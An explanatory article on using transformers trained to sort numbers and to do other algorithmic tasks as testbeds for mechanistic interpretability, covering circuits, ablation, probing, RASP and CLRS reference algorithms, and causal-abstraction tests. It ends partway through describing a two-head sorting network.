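# Neural networks trained on sorting and other algorithmic tasks as testbeds for interpretability

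## Why train a network to sort numbers, and how does one look inside it?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights. Training tunes the weights until the function gives the outputs its makers want, but nobody writes down the steps the finished network uses to produce them. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover those steps from the weights and from the activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes between input and output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with behavioural study, which looks only at a network's inputs and outputs.

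Much of this work uses tasks for which nobody needs a neural network, and sorting a list of numbers is the clearest example. Every major programming language has a fast sorting routine that makes no mistakes, whereas a network needs a great many examples to learn to sort and may then fail on a longer list. In *Higher Embedding Dimension Creates a Stronger World Model*, Bhalla, Fan and colleagues (2025) mention that deep learning has found improvements to sorting that a standard C++ library adopted. However, they train their own networks to study how a network does a task that people already know how to do.

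Sorting is an algorithmic task, meaning that a short, exact rule determines the correct output. Other examples are adding two numbers and checking that every bracket in a string has a partner.

### The sorting task

Take the list 7, 5, 12, 3. The experimenter writes the question and the answer as one sequence, with a separator between them:

[7, 5, 12, 3, SEP, 3, 5, 7, 12]

Each number is one token, the unit of the network's input, and SEP is also a token. The network reads from left to right and predicts the next token at every position.

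| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 7 | 5 | 12 | 3 | SEP | 3 | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Correct prediction | – | – | – | – | 3 | 5 | 7 | 12 | – |

The first four positions hold random numbers, which the network cannot predict, so training ignores its outputs there. Scoring starts at SEP, where the correct output is the smallest number. The output at the final 12 is also ignored because the list is already complete. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals, 2025) uses this format and scores the same positions. A mask stops each position from using anything to its right, so the network can practise all four predictions in a single pass without copying the answers from the second half. After training, the network receives only the unsorted numbers and SEP. It outputs one number, takes that number as its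 next input, and repeats the process.

The tokens are bare symbols, so nothing in the input marks 7 as larger than 5, and a network has to learn the order of the numbers from the examples, as Bhalla and colleagues observe of theirs. The lists also contain no repeated numbers. With repeats, a network would have to track how many copies of each value to output. According to Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, a single attention layer (the transformer component described below) cannot do that without information about position.

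The sorting tasks are small. Urdshals and Urdshals mostly study networks that sort ten numbers between 0 and 50. Gatmiry and colleagues mostly train on lists of sixteen numbers, then test on every length from two up to the size of the vocabulary, the set of all numbers the network can handle. Bhalla and colleagues use a different format, in which the network sees a shuffled list, repeatedly chooses two neighbouring numbers to swap, and receives a reward once the list is in order.

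### Reasons for the choice

When a network is trained to sort, the experimenter always knows the right answer, so nobody has to label data or argue over what counts as a good output. Bhalla and colleagues, explaining why they chose sorting, give the intermediate states as much weight as the final one because a half-sorted list has a clear meaning. A researcher can therefore compare what the network represents halfway through with what is true of the list at that moment.

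A program can generate as much training data as needed. Gatmiry and colleagues draw 4,096 fresh lists for each of 60,000 training steps, about 246 million lists in all. In one of their settings, each list contains 16 different numbers out of 128, which allows roughly 2 × 10³³ sequences, so the same list almost never appears twice. The network therefore cannot succeed by memorising answers, and the usual distinction between training data and test data no longer matters, at least for lists of the training length.

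Some versions of the sorting task are small enough to test a network on every possible input. Six numbers can be ordered in 720 ways and eight in 40,320, and Bhalla and colleagues ran their networks on all of these orderings. Nobody can do this with a language model, because its input could be any text that someone might type.

A network trained to sort also learns only one task. A language model stores grammar, facts and arithmetic in the same weights, so a researcher studying one ability has to separate it from the rest. In a network that only sorts, any structure the researcher finds probably has to do with sorting.

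The last reason matters most for interpretability, because it explains why anyone should look inside a network. Many different procedures sort a list and produce the same output. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) illustrated this with the related task of deciding whether a sequence of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. They devised six procedures by hand. Four sort the sequence and compare the result with 1, 2, 3 and so on. The other two count, using the fact that if any of the ten numbers is missing, another must appear more than once. Sun and Toneva wrote all six in RASP, a small programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer, turned them into networks, and made 100 variants of each. All 600 networks were at least 96 per cent accurate, so their answers alone would give little basis for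 telling which ones sort and which ones count.

Those networks were built to differ, but trained networks also differ without being designed to. Gatmiry and colleagues found that networks with perfect accuracy at the training length fall into two groups. When they removed the second attention layer, networks in one group still sorted, while those in the other failed completely. Bhalla and colleagues varied the embedding dimension, the number of values a network uses to represent each token. For six-number lists, accuracy was close to 100 per cent from a dimension of about 6, but their measure of how faithfully the network represents the order of the whole list kept rising until about 30.

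Looking inside does not settle every such question, though, because more than one explanation may fit the weights equally well. Sun and Toneva cite a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues that different circuits (sets of network parts that together produce a behaviour) can carry out the same algorithm, and that one circuit can fit more than one algorithmic description.

Researchers now expect more from these tasks than they did in earlier work. In 2022 Neel Nanda listed 200 open problems in mechanistic interpretability, and two exercises in the tutorial *explaining the transformer circuits framework by example* come from that list, including one on a network that finds the largest number in a list. The case for algorithmic problems was fairly modest then. Newcomers could practise on them, researchers could test new tools where the answer was already known, and with luck a puzzling effect in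 large networks would also appear in one small enough to analyse in detail.

By 2025 and 2026, researchers were treating small networks more as experimental subjects. Urdshals and Urdshals vary the list length, the range of numbers, the number of attention heads and the spacing of the training data, and observe how the network's internal organisation changes, which they say would be impossible with larger models. Such experiments are feasible because small networks take little compute to train. Bhalla and colleagues trained 475 networks, and Gatmiry and colleagues trained 100 for each setting in one of their experiments, so both groups can report how often a mechanism appears.

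### The hope that mechanisms recur

This effort would be of limited interest if every network worked in its own way. Researchers hope that the universality hypothesis holds, which Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) describe in *On the geometry and topology of representations* as the idea that similar networks trained on similar data will form similar circuits. Urdshals and Urdshals extend the idea across sizes and architectures, and compare small networks to the simple organisms that biologists study to learn about more complex ones.

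Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, in which similar features, attention patterns and circuits recur across models and tasks, from strong universality, in which the internal representations themselves converge on one shared form. They find decent support for the weak version. Support for the strong version rests mostly on measures of similarity between representations, and recent studies have found those results fragile. If only weak universality holds, even a complete account of one network may fail to describe another.

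Algorithmic tasks have also supplied some of the evidence against the universality hypothesis. In 2023 Zhong and colleagues reported that networks trained on the same modular addition problem (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face) had learned quite different circuits. If so, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues point out, a large language model might contain many unrelated circuits for a single task, and finding them all could be combinatorially hard. But they argue that the modular addition networks do share one underlying geometry, under certain conditions on how the networks embed the numbers. Gatmiry and colleagues, who describe two kinds of sorting network, call universality a "recurring hope" and think recent work has complicated it.

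The hypothesis contains two claims. The first is that small networks trained in the same way turn out alike, which sorting can test directly because it is easy to train another hundred networks. The second is that mechanisms in small networks reappear in large ones, and training more small networks to sort cannot establish this.

### Inside a transformer

Most recent sorting studies use transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer first turns each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. The embedding is $W_E t$, where $t$ is a column of zeros with a single 1 marking the token, and the matrix $W_E$ holds one learned column per token. The main network of Urdshals and Urdshals has 52 tokens (the numbers 0 to 50 and SEP), and each embedding has 96 entries.

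From then on every position in the sequence carries a vector of this length, which researchers call the residual stream. Each component of the network reads the vector and adds its own output to it. At the end an unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the vector into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

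$$p_a = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

Training lowers the loss, here the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct number.

In a transformer, only attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes three vectors from the residual stream $x$: a query $W_Q x$, a key $W_K x$ and a value $W_V x$. The score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at $j$, divided by the square root of the vectors' dimension. Softmax turns the scores at position $i$ into weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to 1, with zero weight on every later position. The head then averages the values using these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds the product to the residual stream at $i$.

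Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, rearranged these operations in a way that most later work on sorting relies on. For a transformer with one layer of attention and nothing else, and leaving aside position and some rescaling, the logits at position $i$ are

$$W_U W_E\, t_i \;+\; \sum_{h}\sum_{j} A^h_{ij}\; W_U W^h_O W^h_V W_E\, t_j$$

where $h$ runs over the heads. The first term is a direct path from the current token to the output. The rest comes from the heads, and each head splits into two matrices with a row and a column for every token.

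The QK circuit, $W_E^\top W_Q^\top W_K W_E$, determines which tokens a head attends to. Its entry for tokens $a$ and $b$ is the attention score (before the division) that $a$ gives to $b$. The OV circuit, $W_U W_O W_V W_E$, determines how attending to a token affects the output. Its column for token $b$ gives how much full attention to $b$ would raise or lower the logit of each possible output. Elhage and colleagues justify studying the two circuits separately with a thought experiment. If one runs the network once, records all the attention weights, and runs it again with those weights frozen, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens.

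In a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a single OV circuit has about 2.5 billion entries. With 52 tokens, it has 2,704, few enough for a person to inspect in a coloured plot.

In a made-up example of the two circuits, the network has output 3 and 5 and must now produce 7. Its current token is 5, and it can attend to the tokens 7, 5, 12, 3, SEP, 3, 5. For this current token, the QK circuit gives a score of 4 to the token 7, 2 to the token 12 and 0 to all the others.

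1. Exponentiate the scores. The 7 gets $e^4 \approx 54.6$, the 12 gets $e^2 \approx 7.4$, and the five remaining tokens get 1 each. The total is 67.0.
2. Divide by the total. The 7 receives 81.5 per cent of the attention, the 12 receives 11 per cent, and each remaining token receives 1.5 per cent.
3. Apply the OV circuit. Let it copy, so that full attention to a number adds 10 to that number's own logit and nothing to any other. The logit of 7 becomes 8.15 and that of 12 becomes 1.10. The numbers 3 and 5, each in view twice, get 0.30.
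4. Apply softmax over all 52 tokens, ignoring the direct path. The output 7 has a probability of about 98 per cent.

If an 8 replaces the 12 in the list, the gap, which is the difference between two neighbouring numbers in the sorted list, shrinks from 5 to 1. Scores in the example fall by 0.4 for each step up from 7, so the 8 scores 3.6, almost as high as the 7. Attention to the 7 drops to 57 per cent and the probability of the right answer to about 75 per cent. The smaller gap makes the two candidates harder for the network to distinguish. Gaps come up throughout the research on sorting, partly because longer lists drawn from the same range of numbers have smaller gaps.

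Reading real circuits takes some care. Elhage and colleagues warn that QK entries are not comparable between different current tokens, and that a head may have a zero somewhere because another head already does that part of the job. Position can also hide a pattern. In the tutorial's network for finding the largest number, the QK circuit looked like noise until the tutorial's author added the vectors that encode position, which made it clear that larger numbers drew more attention. The OV circuit had a bright diagonal, which means that it copied whatever the head attended to.

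A full transformer layer follows attention with an MLP, a block of ordinary neurons that works on each position separately:

$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

The function $\sigma$ is often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Because this step is nonlinear, the head's output no longer reaches the logits by matrix multiplication alone. The tutorial describes the OV circuit as splitting into two matrices, one from tokens to neurons and another from neurons to logits. Elhage and colleagues left MLPs out of most of their analysis and reported much less success in understanding them. Urdshals and Urdshals use no MLPs in their sorting network.

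A second layer is even harder to analyze because its queries and keys come from a residual stream that already includes the first layer's output. An attention score can therefore depend on more than the two tokens being compared. Gatmiry and colleagues, who use two layers with MLPs, have to write the second-layer score as a function of four tokens: the two being compared and the token that the first layer attended to from each.

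Some algorithmic studies use recurrent networks, an older design. A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and keeps a single vector of memory, the hidden state, which it updates at each step:

$$h_t = \sigma(W h_{t-1} + U x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the new item and $h_{t-1}$ is the state after the previous one. A transformer can access any earlier number directly, but a recurrent network has only what its state retains. Early attempts to look inside recurrent networks include work from the 1990s, cited by Barez and colleagues, in which Giles, Omlin and others extracted finite automata (simple machines with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them). In 2015 and 2016, researchers inspected individual neurons and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length.

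### Testing what a part does

Researchers can study a trained network in two ways, which Sun and Toneva call top-down and bottom-up. In the top-down approach, a researcher proposes an algorithm and checks whether the network's internals match it. In the bottom-up approach, the researcher first isolates the parts that matter and then tries to work out what they do. For most tasks, the hard part of the top-down approach is thinking of candidate algorithms, but textbooks describe many for sorting. Sun and Toneva stress that a good match is only a necessary condition, so the network may still be doing something else. Both approaches eventually require testing a claim about a particular part of the network, and three kinds of test are common.

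Ablation removes or neutralises a part and measures what the network can still do. The researcher may set the part's output to zero, or to its average over many inputs. Barez and colleagues turn the result into a necessity score:

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{\text{performance without the part}}{\text{performance of the whole network}}$$

Gatmiry and colleagues got unusually clean results with this test. Without the second attention layer, some of their networks still sorted every list, which gives a necessity of 0, and others sorted almost none, which gives a necessity close to 1. None worked without the first attention layer. The converse test, for sufficiency, keeps only the suspected parts and neutralises everything else. Barez and colleagues recommend repeating both tests on randomly chosen parts of the same size, since any damage may hurt performance.

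The apparent effect of an ablation depends on what one measures. When Urdshals and Urdshals replaced the output of one head in a two-head sorting network with its average, accuracy did not change but the loss rose slightly, so the head affected the predictions in a way that accuracy did not capture. Averaging over inputs can also mislead. Gatmiry and colleagues found that most of the networks that cannot sort a list without their second attention layer still predicted correctly, with that layer removed, wherever the next number was exactly one larger than the current one. A network can sometimes compensate for a missing part with the parts that remain, so a harmless ablation does not prove that the part was unused. Even an ablation that severely damages performance does not show what the part computes.

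Probing tests what information a network's activations contain. The researcher records activations on many inputs and trains a small separate model, the probe, to predict some property from them. With a sorting network, the probe might predict the smallest unsorted number from the activations at SEP. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information in a form the probe can extract, but the network may not use it. Barez and colleagues therefore class probing as correlational evidence unless an intervention backs it up. An elaborate probe may also have computed the answer itself. This is a real worry with sorting, because any fact about a list's order can be computed from the numbers in it.

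Direct intervention overwrites an internal quantity with a chosen value and checks whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. One version copies activations from the network's run on one input into its run on another. Gatmiry and colleagues intervened on attention, forcing a layer to attend to a number they chose and counting how often the network then output that number, which they call the hijack success rate. In 23 networks that depend on both attention layers, hijacking the second layer worked nearly every time, regardless of the gap. Hijacking the first layer's direct route to the output lost its effect as the gap grew. This is stronger evidence of what the attention does than ablation can give, because a damaged network can fail in many ways that don't reveal the function of the missing part.

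Even so, a successful hijack proves only that a route can control the output. At the smallest gaps, both interventions succeeded on the same input in about a fifth of cases, so either route could have produced the answer. The experiment does not show which one the network uses without intervention. Forcing all of a head's attention onto an arbitrary number may also put the network into a state it never entered during training. Barez and colleagues add that an intervention that works in one model or setting may fail in another, even when the researcher has identified the mechanism correctly.

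## Which known algorithms serve as reference points?

To identify the procedure a neural network uses to sort, researchers need reference algorithms, which are known procedures they can compare with the network's computation. Every correct sorting algorithm produces the same final list, so researchers have to compare the intermediate steps.

### Textbook sorting algorithms

Four common algorithms sort the list 7, 5, 12, 3 in different ways.

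- **Bubble sort** goes through the list from left to right and swaps any two neighbours that are in the wrong order. Each pass moves the largest remaining number to the end of the unsorted part, so the next pass can stop one place earlier.
- **Insertion sort** keeps the left part of the list in order. It takes the next number and moves it left past every larger one.
- **Selection sort** finds the smallest number in the unsorted part and swaps it with the number at the front of that part.
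- **Merge sort** splits the list into halves, sorts each half in the same way, and merges them by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front numbers.

In the table below, a stage is one pass, one insertion, one selection or one round of merging.

| Algorithm | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble sort | 5 7 3 12 | 5 3 7 12 | 3 5 7 12 | 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 |
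| Insertion sort | 5 7 12 3 | 5 7 12 3 | 3 5 7 12 | 1 + 1 + 3 = 5 |
| Selection sort | 3 5 12 7 | 3 5 12 7 | 3 5 7 12 | 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 |
| Merge sort | 5 7 3 12 | 3 5 7 12 | – | 2 + 3 = 5 |

The counts are close here because the list is short. For sixteen numbers, selection sort makes 120 comparisons and merge sort makes at most 49.

Each algorithm would leave a different trace in a network's activations. Selection sort moves the smallest numbers to their final places first, while bubble sort starts with the largest. Insertion sort puts the left part in order early, but in this example no number is in its final place after either of the first two insertions. A probe could test for any of these patterns, but a researcher has to compare whole sequences of states over many lists because different algorithms can pass through the same state. In this example, bubble sort and merge sort both produce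 5, 7, 3, 12 after their first stage.

Quicksort and heapsort also appear in this research. Quicksort picks one number as a pivot, puts the smaller numbers on its left and the larger ones on its right, and repeats this within each part. Heapsort arranges the numbers in a tree where no number is larger than the one above it, then repeatedly removes the number at the top.

All six algorithms suit a machine that makes one comparison at a time. Mylonas and Spyropoulos note in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026) that in insertion sort, the result of one comparison determines which comparison comes next. An attention head, by contrast, scores all the available pairs of positions at once.

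### Procedures that suit a transformer

Sorting by rank makes use of this parallelism. For each number $x_i$, count the smaller numbers in the list:

$$r_i = \text{the number of positions } j \text{ with } x_j < x_i$$

The count of smaller numbers gives each number's place in the sorted list, starting from zero. In the list 7, 5, 12, 3, 7 has two smaller numbers, 5 has one, 12 has three and 3 has none, so the ranks are 2, 1, 3, 0. Checking each number against the other three takes twelve comparisons, twice as many as bubble sort. But no comparison depends on the result of another, so a single layer can make them all at once.

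A network that sorts by rank should have a head in which each number attends evenly to all smaller numbers. A probe should be able to read each number's rank from the activations. In a later layer, each output position should attend to the number whose rank matches that position.

The successor rule needs no ranks. If the network has just output the number $c$, the next output is

$$\text{next}(c) = \text{the smallest } x_j \text{ in the list with } x_j > c$$

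and the first output, at SEP, is the smallest number overall. From 3 the rule gives 5, from 5 it gives 7, and from 7 it gives 12. Selection sort picks out the numbers in the same order, but it has to keep track of which ones it has already removed. The successor rule needs only the last output. As a result it fails on repeated numbers: given 7, 5, 7, 3, it would output 3, 5, 7 and find nothing larger, losing the second 7.

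In a transformer, the successor rule should appear as an attention head that attends from the current number to the next larger one, with an OV circuit that copies whatever the head attends to. Gatmiry and colleagues note that a single-layer transformer can in theory sort if its embedding is large enough.

### The RASP sorting program

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, created RASP so that people could write procedures like these as short programs, using only steps that a transformer can carry out. A program starts with two sequences, `tokens` (the input) and `indices` (the positions, numbered from 0), and builds new sequences from them with a few operations:

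- Elementwise operations, such as adding 1 or comparing two sequences entry by entry, work on each position separately, like an MLP.
- `select(a, b, <)` marks, for each position, all the positions whose value in `a` is less than this position's value in `b`. The result is a grid of true and false values that acts as an attention pattern.
- `aggregate` takes such a grid and a sequence, and averages the sequence's values over the marked positions, as a head does.
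- `selector_width` counts the marked positions.

*Tracr* (2023), which describes a compiler from RASP to transformer weights, adds that the sequences a program stores correspond roughly to the residual stream.

The sorting program of Weiss and colleagues uses the rank method. With the variables renamed and an option for a start token left out, it comes to five lines:

```
smaller = select(tokens, tokens, <)
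twin    = select(tokens, tokens, ==) and select(indices, indices, <)
rank    = selector_width(smaller or twin)
fetch   = select(rank, indices, ==)
result  = aggregate(fetch, tokens)
```

On the list 7, 5, 12, 3, the program runs as follows.

1. `smaller` marks the smaller numbers for each number. For 7 it marks 5 and 3, for 5 it marks 3, for 12 it marks the other three, and for 3 it marks nothing.
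2. `twin` marks earlier copies of the same number. This list has none.
3. `rank` counts the marks, which gives 2, 1, 3, 0.
4. `fetch` matches each output position to the number with that rank. Position 0 selects the 3, position 1 the 5, position 2 the 7 and position 3 the 12.
5. `result` copies the selected numbers into place, which gives 3, 5, 7, 12.

The second line handles ties. In the list 7, 5, 7, 3, both sevens have two smaller numbers. Without `twin`, both would get rank 2, and output position 3 would have nothing to select. With `twin`, the first 7 also counts toward the second 7's rank, so the ranks are 2, 1, 3, 0 and the output is 3, 5, 7, 7. Equal numbers therefore keep their original order. The full version can also sort one sequence by the values in another, such as names by age, where this order matters.

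The counting step needs a trick because attention produces averages, and the number of items can't be recovered from an average alone. A start token with the value 1 is placed at the front of the input, and every number has the value 0. A position that attends equally to the start token and to $w$ numbers then receives $1/(w+1)$. For 12, which has three smaller numbers, the average is 1/4. Inverting it and subtracting 1 gives the count of 3. With a start token, the whole program fits into two layers with one head each, where the first layer counts and the second moves the numbers.

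Weiss and colleagues trained transformers of this size to sort sequences of up to 100 tokens. Unlike the networks described so far, these produced the whole sorted list at once, and every position could attend to the entire input. They averaged 99.8 per cent accuracy, but their attention patterns did not fully match the program's. Transformers with only one layer reached 99.0 per cent, or 99.9 per cent with a second head and a wider embedding.

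The one-layer networks spread their attention fairly evenly over the input, which Weiss and colleagues interpret as a form of bucket sort. The network counts how often each possible token occurs, and each position computes its output from these counts. For 7, 5, 12, 3, each number has a count of 1, and the third output is the value where the running total reaches three, which is 7. This method never compares two numbers in the list, but it requires a limited set of possible tokens, here 100.

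Weiss and colleagues also trained a transformer with a penalty whenever its attention differed from that of the rank program. It learned similar attention patterns and sorted with 99.0 per cent accuracy. A transformer can therefore carry out the rank program, but ordinary training did not lead it to do so.

The rank program also gives wrong ranks in networks with a mask, like those in the previous section. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) uses a variant called RASP-L, in which `select` by default covers only the current position and earlier ones. The counts for 7, 5, 12, 3 then become 0, 0, 2, 0, so three numbers would be placed first. The 7, for example, gets 0 because both smaller numbers come after it. A masked network could still compute ranks at SEP or later, where `select` can cover the whole list. The successor rule needs no change, since it only operates from SEP onwards.

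### Depth and serial steps

RASP has no loop that repeats until the input meets some condition. Weiss and colleagues left it out because a standard transformer cannot repeat its operations as often as the input requires. In a single forward pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so a two-layer transformer gets two rounds of attention whether the list has four numbers or four hundred. Bubble sort may need $n-1$ passes for $n$ numbers, each starting from the result of the one before. A deep network could use a separate layer for each pass, but a long enough list would need more passes than the network has layers.

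Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure this limit as the longest chain of simple operations in which each one needs the result of the last. For one pass of a transformer with $L$ layers, vectors of length $D$ and $T$ tokens, the chain grows no faster than

$$L(\log T + \log D)$$

The $\log T$ appears because attention adds up $T$ numbers, and adding them in pairs takes about $\log_2 T$ rounds. For the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, the upper bound is $11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$ steps, so doubling the length of the text raises the bound by only 20 steps.

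For a recurrent network, the corresponding expression is $(L+T)\log D$, which grows almost in proportion to the length of the input. Such a network could run something like insertion sort by keeping the numbers read so far in order and inserting each new one as it arrives. But its hidden state has a fixed size, so a long enough list would not fit.

A transformer can also get more serial steps by writing out intermediate results, because each token it writes becomes input for the next pass. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a constant-depth transformer with $T$ written steps can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit (a network of simple logic gates) with $T$ gates can solve. The embedding size needs to grow only with the logarithm of the input length. In their experiments, shallow transformers could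 combine a series of permutations only when they wrote out steps. The claim that such tasks require serial work rests on widely accepted but unproven conjectures.

The rank method sorts without a long serial chain, so limited depth rules out some ways of sorting but not the task itself. The networks in the previous section output one number per pass, which suits the outer loop of selection sort, where each pass finds the next smallest number. The successor rule is essentially that loop with the search done in parallel. Bubble sort and insertion sort fit this format badly. In the example, both bring the 3 to the front only at their last stage, so a network using either one would have to finish sorting before it could produce its first output.

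### Inputs, hints and outputs: the CLRS benchmark

Some researchers train a network on the steps of a textbook algorithm instead of only comparing the finished network with the algorithm. *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) provides data for this. CLRS stands for Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein, who wrote the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*. From 94 algorithms and data structures in the book, the DeepMind team kept 30, including insertion sort, bubble sort, heapsort and quicksort. They dropped merge sort because it needs extra working memory, which they saw no single best way to represent.

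Each example in the benchmark consists of inputs, outputs and hints, which are the intermediate states of the algorithm. The data is a graph, a set of nodes with links between them. For a sort, each number in the list is a node, with its value and original position as inputs. The output is a pointer from each number to the one before it in sorted order, except that the first number points to itself. The benchmark avoids numerical outputs because their scores could depend on how an architecture represents numbers.

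The hints for insertion sort record these pointers after every insertion:

| Step | Order | 7 points to | 5 points to | 12 points to | 3 points to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 7 5 12 3 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Insert 5 | 5 7 12 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Insert 12 | 5 7 12 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Insert 3 | 3 5 7 12 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 3 |

Two further hints mark the number being inserted and the place where it belongs. During training, the network predicts the next step's hints from its current state, and the loss includes errors on both the hints and the final output. In the standard set-up, training lists have 16 items and test lists have 64.

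The hints record the result of each insertion but not the comparisons that lead to it. To insert the 3, the textbook version compares it with 12, then 7, then 5. The benchmark omits these comparisons because a network that processes all the nodes in parallel can find the right place in one step. If a network matches the hints, it makes the same insertions in the same order, but we can infer little about its individual comparisons. Training on hints does not guarantee that a network will follow this sequence. Mylonas and Spyropoulos found that a network trained this way often had the sorted order in its activations well before insertion sort would have finished.

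Markeeva, McLeish and colleagues (2024), in *The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark*, converted the same 30 algorithms into text for language models. In their format, the example becomes:

```
insertion_sort:
key: [7 5 12 3], initial_trace: [7 5 12 3]
trace | pred:
[5 7 12 3], [5 7 12 3] | [3 5 7 12]
```

The model receives the first two lines and the heading of the third, and has to write the rest. To save space, the trace records only the variable that becomes the answer. For a sort, this is the list after each step, without the markers for the number being inserted and its place. The trace still includes steps that change nothing, like the insertion of 12 here, partly because they indicate how many steps the task needs.

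On CLRS-Text, Markeeva and colleagues score only the final list, which must match exactly. A model could therefore write a faulty trace and still get full marks, so a high score does not by itself show that the model follows insertion sort.

### What counts as a match

First, the algorithm must predict the network's outputs, including its mistakes. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) counts a program as faithful if it agrees with the network at every scored position on at least 90 per cent of inputs. This is stricter than checking that both usually sort correctly, but the two can still disagree on up to one input in ten. Different algorithms can also pass if they produce the same outputs.

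A stronger test changes an intermediate value in both the algorithm and the network. Suppose the algorithm computes $v = f(x)$ from the list $x$ and then produces the output $g(x, v)$. The researcher takes a base list $b$ and a source list $s$, and runs the algorithm on the base with the value of $v$ from the source:

$$g(b, f(s))$$

The researcher copies the corresponding activations from the network's source run into its base run. If the network implements the algorithm, its output should match the algorithm's for every pair of lists. Researchers call this framework causal abstraction.

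For the rank method, let the base be 7, 5, 12, 3 and the source 5, 7, 12, 3. The numbers in the source have ranks 1, 2, 3, 0, counting from zero. Copying these ranks into the base run puts 7 second and 5 third, so the program outputs 3, 7, 5, 12. If the network gives the same wrong list, that is good evidence that its output depends on stored ranks. To test the successor rule, the researcher instead waits until the network has just output 5, then replaces its representation of the current number with that of 7. The next output should be 12.

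It is hard to find where a network stores a value such as a rank, because the value may be spread over many neurons. Researchers often train an alignment map, a reversible transformation of the activations that gives the value its own coordinates. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any network matches any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. In one experiment, they obtained perfect scores on untrained language models with random weights.

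Most studies restrict the map to linear functions, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Parasite Features* that this does not rule out false matches. In their hypothetical example, a language model has an extra neuron that registers whether a sentence's subject is a man or a woman but affects nothing else. A linear map can combine this neuron with the direction in the activations that makes the next verb singular or plural. Intervening to change the subject's gender then appears to switch "is" to "are", although the model never uses gender to choose the verb's number. The researchers also found such false matches in trained language models, on both grammar and two-digit addition.

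A network can also match more than one algorithm. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough to check every candidate explanation, and found that several algorithms passed the causal test on the same network. It therefore makes sense to test rival algorithms too, and to run the test on an untrained network as a control. If the untrained network passes, the match probably comes from the alignment map rather than from anything the trained network learned.

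Researchers can also test a proposed algorithm on new versions of the task, such as longer lists or runs of consecutive numbers in sorting. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that a general algorithm should predict behaviour beyond the cases that suggested it. Correct predictions make it more credible that the network uses the algorithm, but wrong ones are harder to interpret, since a network may follow the right procedure too imprecisely to handle a longer list.

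### Reference procedures for other tasks

Other algorithmic tasks also have known solutions that can serve as reference points. Huang and colleagues treat both bracket counting and copying by matching earlier tokens as established hypotheses. The CLRS benchmark includes the Bellman-Ford algorithm for shortest paths. Modular addition has at least two known solutions, the "Clock" and the "Pizza". Both represent numbers as points on circles, so finding circles in a network is not enough to tell which algorithm it uses.

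| Task | Reference procedure | Evidence that a network uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | Fourier or rotation methods: represent each number as an angle on one or more circles, combine the angles and read off the answer | The embeddings form circles, and rotating one number's representation shifts the answer by the predicted amount |
| Checking brackets | Add 1 for each opening bracket and subtract 1 for each closing one; the total must never fall below zero and must end at zero | The activations contain the running total, and changing it changes the verdict as predicted |
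| Copying a repeated sequence | Find an earlier occurrence of the current token and output the token that followed it | One head records each position's previous token, a later head uses that record to find the match, and changing the record redirects the copying |
| Shortest paths | Bellman-Ford: repeatedly update each node's distance to the shortest total available through a neighbour | The stored distances match the algorithm's after every round, and lowering one lowers its neighbours' in the next round wherever the new route is shorter |

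## What does a one-layer transformer do once it has learned to sort?

In 2023 researchers reverse-engineered several transformers with one attention layer and no MLP. The networks trained on lists without repeated numbers used the successor rule, which outputs the smallest number in the list that is larger than the last output. One network that had to handle repeats and had no access to its earlier outputs computed the number at each position in the sorted list separately.

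The two most detailed accounts come from Callum McDougall, who set a sorting network as a public puzzle in October 2023 and published the solution a month later, and from Benjamin Qi and Ziqian Zhong, who trained three networks during a four-day bootcamp in January 2023. Both accounts are early and cover very small networks, but later studies have built on the mechanism they describe.

### McDougall's two-head network

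McDougall's network has one attention layer with two heads and sorts ten different numbers between 0 and 50. Einar and Jasmina Urdshals rebuilt it in *Measuring structure development in algorithmic transformers*, and their sorting network, described earlier, has the same design.

SEP attends to the smallest number in the list, and each later position attends mainly to the smallest number larger than its own. The OV circuit copies the attended number to the output.

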